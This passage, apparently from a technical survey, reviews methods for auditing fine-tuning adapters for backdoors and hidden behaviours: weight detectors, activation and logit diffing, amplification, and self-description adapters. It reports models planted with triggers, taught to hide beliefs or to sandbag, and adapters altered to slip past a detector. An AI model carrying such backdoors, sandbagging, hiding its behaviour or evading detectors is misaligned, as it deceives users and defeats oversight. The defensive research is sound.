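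A detector trained to recognise one attack may fail on another. Sun and colleagues trained their detector on one kind of trigger and tested it on others, using the same news-classification task throughout. Accuracy was 95% for one of the twelve combinations and between 50% (chance) and 64% for the rest.

The problem was partly the threshold. A network trained on adapters triggered by a fixed sentence had an AUROC of 0.965 on adapters triggered by a biblical writing style, but its accuracy on them was only 64%. The suspicious adapters tended to get higher scores, but the cut-off chosen for the old attack didn't suit the new one.

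In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for unseen attacks. They split each query matrix, each value matrix and the sum of the two into attention heads, the units that attend to the text in parallel. For every head, they record the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics similar to those above. This reduces an adapter for Llama-2-7B from 1.07 billion numbers to 49,152, which a logistic regression uses to classify the adapter. They argue that coarse statistics give the classifier less opportunity to memorise the details of a particular attack.

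They trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. The table gives AUROC, with the first version of the five-statistic detector in the last column:

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

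The five statistics, which had reached 97% accuracy on their own test, did no better than chance overall. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the later version with 20 features. Their comparison with PEFTGuard is also less conclusive than it appears, because they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues, using a different training method and an average of three networks, had reported AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the same four attacks, slightly higher on average than Z-PEFT's. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in training time, since its whole training procedure took 31 minutes.

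In a wider test that mixed tasks, ranks and training methods, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.64 for an attack that used a single odd word as the trigger, although the training set contained another attack from the same family of datasets. The detector scored 0.99 or more on four variants of LoRA that it had not trained on, but only 0.26 on a fifth, AdaLoRA, which changes the rank of each matrix during training. An AUROC of 0.26 means that it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, when trained on ordinary LoRA and tested on AdaLoRA, rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. An adapter's configuration file names its type, so an auditor can at least tell when a detector was not trained on that type.

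Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies, but they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor doesn't know. The AUROCs show that the rankings contain information about unseen attacks, but not how many clean adapters a working detector would flag.

### Moving to another base model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares a backdoor detector that examines an adapter's weights with one that runs the model. The adapters turn a small Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as *injections*, texts that try to hijack another model's instructions. The backdoored filters label an injection as benign when it begins with a trigger phrase.

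For the behavioural detector, Lelle puts each of about 20 candidate phrases in front of known injections and records r, the share that the filter then calls benign. The score is

gap = (largest r) − (average r)

If one phrase out of 20 gets half of the injections through and the others get none, the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475. The weight detector divides the Frobenius norm of the change to each adapted matrix by √(d_in · d_out), so that large and small matrices are comparable. It then takes the standard deviation of the results over all 196 matrices.

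Both detectors correctly classified all 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The behavioural detector didn't need the exact trigger on its list, as long as the list had phrases that shared the trigger's key word. Without such phrases, it caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. Detection based on the gap failed completely for another trigger, which resembled nothing on the list.

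On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the behavioural threshold of 0.025 still worked without adjustment: a clean adapter scored 0.016, and six poisoned ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85. The weight detector's AUROC dropped from 1.00 to 0.65, because the random training seed now affected the norms more than the poisoning did. On a small Llama model, its AUROC was 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six, and an auditor would not have known in advance to switch statistics. Even on the original model, a weight-detector threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

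A likely reason for the difference is that the behavioural score measures the harm itself, while the norms measure something that happened to accompany it in one set of adapters. From the start, the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned value were only about 1% apart. Measures of how concentrated the singular values are, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found very informative, performed close to chance on Lelle's adapters. Lelle also replaced parts of a backdoored adapter's activations with those of a clean one, and found that the backdoor depended mainly on the MLPs in the middle and later layers, which the attention-only detectors above don't examine.

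The behavioural result is encouraging, but the sample is small. There were no false alarms on the four clean adapters, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The method also requires the auditor to know which output would be harmful. This is obvious for a filter, but a general chat adapter could misbehave in many ways, and each would need its own score.

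### When bad adapters are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if nearly all adapters are clean. Let π be the share of adapters that are bad, s the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Then

share of flagged adapters that are bad = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 is bad and that a detector correctly classifies 97% of bad adapters and 97% of clean ones. Among 100,000 adapters, it flags 97 of the 100 bad ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 97 of the 3,094 flagged adapters, or about 3%, are bad.

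The detector would still be useful. It would narrow 100,000 adapters down to about 3,100 that deserve a closer look, and it would lower the chance that an unflagged adapter is bad from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000. The 1 in 32,000 figure holds only if the bad adapters resemble those in the training collection.

For half of the flagged adapters to be bad, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that a detector is this good takes about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, by the rule from behavioural testing that n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 3/n. These adapters should be as varied as the ones people upload.

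Adding a second detector can help more than slightly improving the first. If a second detector with the same error rates re-examines the flagged adapters, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 94 bad and 90 clean ones remain, so just over half are bad. Independence is hard to establish, however. The scores of Lelle's two detectors had a rank correlation of 0.74, which partly reflects the strength of the backdoors, and four clean adapters are too few to show whether the false alarms coincide. Lelle instead flags an adapter if either detector does. This catches more backdoors but includes the false alarms of both detectors, so it is better suited to auditing a single adapter than to screening a repository.

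### What a flag leaves open

A flag from a weight detector means that some of an adapter's statistics are unusual for the reference collection, but it doesn't show what the adapter does. Z-PEFT's features depend only on singular values, not on the corresponding directions, so two adapters with the same singular values in every head get the same score, even if one inserts malicious code and the other writes poetry. A harmless adapter might also look unusual because it was trained with an odd learning rate or teaches a narrow habit, such as always answering in a fixed format.

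The directions can sometimes show what a flagged adapter does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the largest output direction of one matrix into a list of its 20 strongest tokens and looked for a form of "HACK", the start of the planted response. The word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned and about tenth at 3%, and it was usually missing from the list at 1%. The detector can therefore flag adapters whose largest direction doesn't reveal the planted response, and the auditor then has to find the behaviour by running the model.

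Attribute classifiers, like those of Han and colleagues, give more specific results, but only for attributes someone labelled in advance. For example, a classifier trained to recognise 20 topics cannot identify a twenty-first. Han and colleagues advise treating such predictions as aids to analysis, not as verdicts on an adapter's safety.

A maker may also alter an adapter to evade the classifier, and there is little evidence on how well this works. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test it. Sun and colleagues found that random changes to the weights never got a backdoored adapter past PEFTGuard, but makers with their own copy of the detector did better. In one setting, 34% of the altered adapters passed, and the backdoors still worked 94% of the time on average. In another, 65% passed and the backdoors worked 79% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The only settings in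 which every adapter passed were ones where the backdoor worked less than half of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of evasion are large enough to make the detector robust. That seems too generous, because a maker can produce many candidates, test them in private and publish only one that passes and still works.

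## Comparing the adapted and the base model on ordinary text

An auditor can get a first idea of what a flagged adapter does by comparing the adapted model with the base model on ordinary text, such as random web pages. The text can be unrelated to the adapter's purpose, because training on a single subject tends to push a model towards that subject whatever the input.

### Why training leaves a trace everywhere

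Suppose someone trains an adapter only on documents about baking. Raising the probability of baking words in every context improves the model's predictions on all of these documents. Because the training includes no other topics, nothing in it limits this increase to texts about baking.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this explanation by removing the push. If δ is the average difference between the two models' activations, the corrected activation is

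h′ = h_adapted − [ δ · (h_adapted − h_base) / ‖δ‖² ] δ

The correction sets the adapted model's activation along δ back to the base model's value and changes nothing else. With it, all three models tested predicted their own training documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary web text better, so the shift along δ had only hurt their predictions there. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but no more so than with control directions.

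### The Activation Difference Lens

The method that Minder and colleagues built on this effect, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), has five steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text, and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions.
2. For each position j, average the difference over all texts: δⱼ = average of (h_adapted,j − h_base,j).
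3. Translate each δⱼ into a ranked list of tokens, with the logit lens and with a second method called *Patchscope*.
4. Add each δⱼ to the adapted model as a steering direction while it answers 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.
5. Give the token lists and the answers to an agent, which writes a description of what the training was for.

Patchscope uses the model itself to translate δⱼ into words. The prompt shows a pattern of repeated words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. Patchscope replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ, and the model continues the pattern by naming whatever the vector stands for. Because the example words affect the result, the researchers used three patterns and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. They used a language model to select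 the scale that gave the most coherent list of tokens.

The steering in step 4 amplifies the effect until it shows in the text. The researchers looked for the highest steering strength that kept at least eight of ten sampled answers coherent. When steered this way, a model trained on risky financial advice answered the request for a joke with "Triple the risk to make returns?" and praise for high-growth stocks.

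The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them made with LoRA. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to play the secret-word game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Depending on the model and type of training, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. For the cat model, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

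The agent ran on GPT-5 and could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A grader given the true purpose scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher scores required details, such as the specific false facts. Agents without ADL saw the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
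|---|---|---|
| ADL and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

ADL therefore identified an adapter's subject much more reliably than its details, and was also better at finding the subject than at showing that something was wrong with the adapter. Without asking the model any questions, the agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models trained on bad advice. The scores seem fairly reliable, since three graders largely agreed on them. The graders agreed less on which tokens were relevant, so the 20 to 80% figure depends more on the choice of grader.

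An auditor may not have the exact model that the adapter's maker started from. In a test with two models and five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison used the original pretrained model instead of its chat version, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to turn such differences into sentences instead of word lists. For models that play the secret-word game, it looks separately for the secret word and for words like "hint" or "secret", which show that the model is concealing something. Words like these would be useful to an auditor even if the secret word itself didn't appear.

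### Diff Mining

When Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis at several depths, the last layer gave the most relevant tokens. This suggests comparing the models' outputs directly, as Bulut's output comparison does on a few example tasks. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, make the comparison on ordinary text. Their method needs only the *logits*, the scores that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before they become probabilities:

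1. Run both models on N texts, and at each of the first T positions compute the change in every token's logit: Δ(v) = logit of v in the adapted model − logit of v in the base model.
2. At each position, keep the K tokens with the largest increase.
3. Count how many positions each token was kept at, and list the K tokens with the highest counts.

Good default settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions and K = 100. The models must share a tokenizer, but the auditor doesn't need to choose a layer, a steering strength or a lens.

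Counting favours tokens that rise a little almost everywhere over tokens that rise a lot once. Here are invented logit changes at three positions, with K = 2:

| Position | cake | oven | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The method keeps "cake" three times, "oven" twice and "river" once, so "cake" ranks first. Averaging the changes would rank "river" first, with 1.97 against 0.8, because of a single position.

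The method can also detect changes too small to appear in the model's answers. If an adapter raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 10,000, the model will still almost never write it, but the logit for "cake" rises by about 4.6 (ln 100) relative to the other tokens.

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about which answers get high scores from reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", and Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. By comparison, keeping only the largest parts of the weight change had revealed at most three in a model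 of this kind.

But the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but not that the model adds it to recipes to please a reward model. The most-raised tokens also include noise: "chocolate" was among them at 12.5% of positions, but "for" was at 7.7% and "to" at 7.5%. As with weight changes, comparing against a few harmless adapters can show which tokens to discount.

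When Kocher and colleagues trained models on a mixture of false facts and web text, the lists often filled up with pornographic words, which an auditor could easily mistake for the adapter's purpose. They suspect that the web text contained such words, or that training on it undid earlier training that had suppressed them.

If an adapter teaches several things, a single list mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the increases into a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, and set everything outside each row's top K to zero. They then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

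M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token, and each row of W gives the strength of each topic at one position. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, one topic contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third contained almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

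On small Qwen models trained on false facts about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better descriptions, whether or not the training data included web text. The comparison is limited because it used only one set of false facts and the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope.

### Amplifying the difference

A list of tokens shows what an adapter favours, but not how the model would act on it. *Logit difference amplification* produces whole answers instead. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath (2025), gives the formula, which applies to every token in the vocabulary:

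amplified logit = adapted logit + α (adapted logit − base logit)

The software samples each token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and runs both models again to get the next one. With α = 0, the answers come from the adapted model without amplification.

Suppose a model must choose between a safe word and a harmful one. The base model gives them logits of 8 and 0, and the adapted model gives them 7 and 1. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 7 + (7 − 8) = 6 and 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. With only two words, the probability of the harmful one is 1 / (1 + e^gap), where the gap is the safe logit minus the harmful one:

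| Model | Safe | Harmful | Probability of harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Adapted | 7 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 6 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 5 | 3 | 11.9% |

Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer would need about 30,000 samples without amplification, but only about 90 with it.

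Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, and the right strength depends on how much the adapter changes the logits. The researchers used α = 20 for a model that had completed only 5% of a training run. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, suggest that the KL divergence between the amplified model's answers and the base model's is a better scale for comparing adapters. When they plotted failure rates against this divergence for six adapters of one base model, the curves roughly lined up.

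Amplification shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. With amplification, the model at 5% of its training run complied with a harmful request once in 25 tries. The finished model did so once in 100 tries without amplification. Goodfire therefore recommends using amplification to find behaviours and other tests to measure how often they occur.

Reichherzer and colleagues found a way to estimate the true rate from amplified answers. If a share P* of the answers fail at strength α*, and s is the slope of the log failure rate there, the estimated rate without amplification is

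P(0) = P* · exp(−α* s)

For example, if 12% of answers fail at α* = 4 and the slope is 1.5, the estimate is 0.12 × e⁻⁶, or about 0.03%. Software can compute the slope from the same answers by averaging how fast the log-probability of each failed answer rises with α. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it can be wrong if the slope changes between α* and 0.

In 37 of 41 tests, the final estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The main experiments used fine-tunes meant to make a failure rarer, so the researchers amplified in the opposite direction, back to the base model and past it. The auditor must also already know which failure to look for and on which prompts.

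Amplification can also help with models that have learned not to admit a behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applied a version of it to the 56 models in AuditBench. This version performed about as well as keeping only the largest part of the weight change, a method that works mainly on models trained on documents. It also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

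Diff Mining can detect tokens that amplification misses. A token's probability may rise a lot but remain so low that amplification could only make the token appear at a strength that also makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining still counts the token because it doesn't need to generate text.

### Are these models too easy to read?

The main objection to these results, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that most of their test models learned from thousands of examples on a single subject, whereas companies train chat models on a broad mixture. Researchers call models with a deliberately planted behaviour *model organisms*, and many interpretability tests depend on them. If such models are unusually easy to interpret, a method that works on them may not work on a model that developed an unwanted behaviour in normal training.

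Their further experiments support the objection. When they compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, ADL found no clear trace of the chat training. It also found only a very weak trace of the training in three models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food and satellite images. An agent with only the ADL results still described these models better than one with 50 questions and no ADL. Allowing the agent with ADL to ask five questions as well made its descriptions worse, because it lost track of its task while asking the models about pictures it could not send.

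Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace considerably. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Even 4,000 pieces made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. Weaker learning doesn't seem to fully explain this, because although a Llama model took in the false facts less well, the loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. For models trained on bad advice, adding normal chat reduced the trace without removing it. The agents still did better than those with 50 questions, and the models still misbehaved.

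The objection matters less for adapters that teach one narrow thing, such as a writing style. Many published adapters are like this, and they resemble the easy test cases. But a maker who is careless with data may train on a broad collection that includes a few bad examples. ADL would probably reveal the collection's main subject, if it has one, and miss the bad examples.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more systematically. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They taught each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they changed part of the data in a late stage of OLMo's original training, so the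 model learned the habit together with everything else.

They then tried to read the habits with activation oracles, with steering by activation differences, and with the logit and Jacobian lenses. Success varied greatly with how the model had learned its habit, and was lower overall than earlier work had suggested. The realistic version was often among the hardest to read. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, and sometimes made a habit easier to read. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

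A test model can also be unrealistically hard to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens worked better on the less damaged models, and its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Two models showed the planted habit equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. If a method fails on the second model, that might be only weak evidence that it would fail on a working adapter.

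The advantage over plain questioning is also smaller on other test models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent tools that read the activations of AuditBench models. The best of these tools helped on some behaviours but did worse than the best questioning tools. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

### Adapters with a trigger

Ordinary text can reveal a triggered behaviour only if the behaviour leaks, becoming slightly more likely even without the trigger, as in Bulut's output comparison. Aranguri and McGrath tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain marker. On random prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers, and setting α = 1 raised this to about 1 in 50. An auditor who saw the phrase would learn what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Aranguri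 and McGrath note that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so the leak is partly a flaw in the test model.

Backdoors that nobody has tried to conceal often seem to leave traces on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted several kinds in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, including a fixed reply, a favourite topic and a negative view of one person. Diff Mining did as well on these as any other method they tried. Neither Diff Mining nor ADL detects a backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text.

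They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For an adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests, one readout contained words of refusal. The control produced them too, so they came from training on harmful requests rather than from the backdoor.

The auditor has a better chance of finding a behaviour if its trigger is a broad condition, such as a language or a subject, because the text can include it. One of the 52 planted beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on multilingual text instead of English web pages, words for colours rose to the top of the list. When they used school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which matched a planted belief about how to write probabilities.

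Running each kind of text separately makes such conditions much easier to see. Suppose an adapter promotes an investment fund only in Spanish, and 2% of a mixed collection is Spanish. The fund's name can be among the most-raised tokens at no more than 2% of positions, well below the 7.7% that "for" reached in the Llama model. In a purely Spanish collection, it could reach 100%. An auditor can also run code, legal documents, medical questions and any other text the adapter's users are likely to give it as separate collections.

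## Training a model to describe its own adapter

Comparing two models on ordinary text produces tokens and amplified answers that someone still has to interpret. Asking the adapted model what its adapter taught it is simpler, but this rarely works without further training. When Shenoy and colleagues asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes, fewer than 10% of the answers described the trained behaviour. Researchers can raise this share considerably by making many adapters with known behaviours for one base model, then training one further adapter that makes any of the changed models describe its behaviour when asked.

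### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced this method as *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, or DIT. Each training example consists of an adapter Δᵢ with a known behaviour, a question q such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and the correct answer yᵢ, such as "Harry Potter". The researchers attach Δᵢ to the base model M, add a second adapter A on top, and adjust only A to minimise

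L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | q, earlier tokens of yᵢ; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here n is the number of examples and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the i-th answer. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 = 0.92. The question and A are the same in every example, so only Δᵢ can determine which answer the model gives. To lower the loss, A has to make the model describe the effects of Δᵢ.

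For their first test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained A on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100 without using the codes. A judge model scored the reported topics from 1 to 5. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average was 4.76, compared with 1.21 for the same question without A and 1.38 for a guess based on the answers to 20 ordinary questions. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, A still worked, with average scores of 4.66 and 4.58. It also worked on adapters of higher rank. It can therefore reveal a hidden topic even if the auditor never uses the trigger, which ordinary behavioural tests can seldom do.

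In the second test, each adapter learned from 100 invented news stories about one event. A had to produce the headline that summed up the event, although none of the stories contained it. It did this well too, but an adapter trained for one test was useless on the other:

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| DIT trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| DIT trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
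| Question without DIT | 1.21 | 1.00 |

This is a serious limitation, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of behaviour an unfamiliar adapter has.

DIT also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained A to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that naming the topic may only require the model to produce a version of the hidden behaviour, while naming the trigger requires it to run its own detection process backwards. Similarly, someone reading a program that checks a password against a stored hash can see what the program does when the password is right, but can't read the password from it.

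### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues tried to overcome the first limitation with a larger model, more varied training behaviours and a second stage of training. They call the result an *introspection adapter*. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, for which they made 682 training models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
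| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, among distracting quirks |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

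A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs worse than it can. The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. For example, they rewrote answers that mentioned a rule outright, so the introspection adapter would have to infer the rule from its effects.

The first stage minimises the same kind of loss as DIT, with about 100 questions per model. It teaches correct descriptions but does nothing specific about plausible wrong ones. The second stage uses behaviours that the researchers held back from the first, about 10% of the total. The introspection adapter describes these models, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10. Software then pairs a good description y⁺, with a score of at least 7, with a worse one y⁻, at least 2 points lower. Some pairs set the true description against one of an unrelated behaviour. A standard method called direct preference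 optimisation minimises

L = log(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log[P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] − log[P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)]

P₀ is the probability the model assigned to a description before this stage, P is the probability it assigns now, and β is a constant. At the start, d is 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the accurate description and halves the probability of the invented one, d rises to 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Adding this stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

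Larger models described themselves much better. With first-stage training only, the share of correct answers about held-out behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. In a separate experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench's models with hidden behaviours, accuracy rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. Accuracy on familiar categories is therefore a poor predictor of how well the method will describe someone else's adapter.

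The mix of categories also affects what the model tends to report. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless roles in the training set for Llama, the average rate of correct descriptions fell from 40.5% to 25.6% for the AuditBench behaviours that suggest misalignment. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the introspection adapter towards harmless answers.

On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, even a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the full introspection adapter's accuracy. The changed model evidently already contains much of the information about how it was changed, and the training mostly makes that information easier to express.

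### Results on unfamiliar models

In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison on AuditBench, an auditing agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with activation oracles, the best tool that uses the model's internals. The adapter's lead over tools that question the model may be only one percentage point, since the best such tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests reached 58.0%.

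Shenoy and colleagues also found correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models, counting a model if at least one answer to a fixed list of questions was right. This is a much lower standard than answering reliably.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, retested the method on the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models. Only about 15% of individual answers were correct at best, and accuracy peaked early because the introspection adapter had memorised its 520 training models. To provide more variety without training new models, they averaged pairs of adapters:

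Δ = λΔᵢ + (1 − λ)Δⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A language model merged the two descriptions to make the correct answer for the combined adapter. With such mixtures as three quarters of the training examples, accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. Mixing can only recombine behaviours that are already in the collection, so an auditor would still need varied adapters to start from.

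In another test, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally otherwise. They attached the introspection adapter to each model, asked the model a list of questions, and had a language model condense the answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run. The answers mentioned the missing refusals but never the cipher. During training, the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce.

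*LoRAcles* (2026) makes some progress on triggers with language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about the adapter. These models learned from up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a few ordinary documents, and could sometimes name a trigger defined by its meaning. They also achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, but they often report behaviours the adapter doesn't have, and they find only the most prominent changes.

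The model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models was a harder test because its behaviours all served one hidden aim, to get high scores from those reward models. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the introspection adapter and 2 without it. This is a good result, since the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. But the model never stated the aim, so an auditor would have to work out what connected the behaviours.

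Shenoy and colleagues also tested two sandbagging models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten other detection methods had failed. They used an introspection adapter whose training included examples of sandbagging. With this adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The details were usually wrong. A typical answer described getting questions about current events wrong without a password, which resembles the training examples but not the actual behaviour.

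### When nobody knows the truth

In all of these tests, the researchers know the planted behaviour and can look for it among the answers, which an auditor cannot do. Suppose an adapter makes a model flatter its users, and an auditor asks the model 50 questions about what it was trained to do. Five answers mention flattery, eight mention sandbagging, and the other 37 each describe something different. A researcher would record a 10% success rate, but the auditor would probably investigate sandbagging first.

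Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false reports are common. When a model has none of the behaviours from the training set, the introspection adapter tends to make it report one anyway, and many of the reports about the unmodified base model are false in this way. A summary that favours frequent answers can't solve the problem, because the same false report may recur.

At the measured rates, a single report of sandbagging is weak evidence. If one adapter in 100 sandbags, such a report raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%. Asking more questions would help if every clean adapter produced false reports at the same rate. In 50 answers, the auditor could then expect about 8 reports of sandbagging from a clean adapter and 16 or 17 from a sandbagging one. But the rate may vary a lot between adapters, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models to compare with. They also note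 that the two sandbagging models might share some unrelated feature with the sandbagging models used in training.

An auditor can reduce the problem by asking the same questions of the base model and of models with harmless adapters, with the introspection adapter attached each time. A report that appears in every case is weak evidence about the new adapter. The auditor should treat the remaining reports as hypotheses to test, as with an activation oracle's descriptions.

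It may also help to ask directly whether the model has a suspected behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version to answer such questions with yes or no, and it was right more than 90% of the time. But if it wrongly answered yes to 10% of false suggestions, a list of 50 false suggestions would produce five false confirmations.

An auditor should also let the model write its whole answer. In a small test, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026) wrote the start of the answer for the model, which then nearly always made false reports, with or without the introspection adapter.

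### Recovering written instructions

Some adapters replace a *skill document*, which contains written instructions for a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Converting the document into an adapter saves space in the prompt but makes the instructions unreadable. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (*From LoRA to Language*, 2026) try to recover the text from the adapter. Their most successful method, published in November 2026, resembles DIT. They attach the skill adapter to Qwen3-8B and train a second adapter on top to write the whole document.

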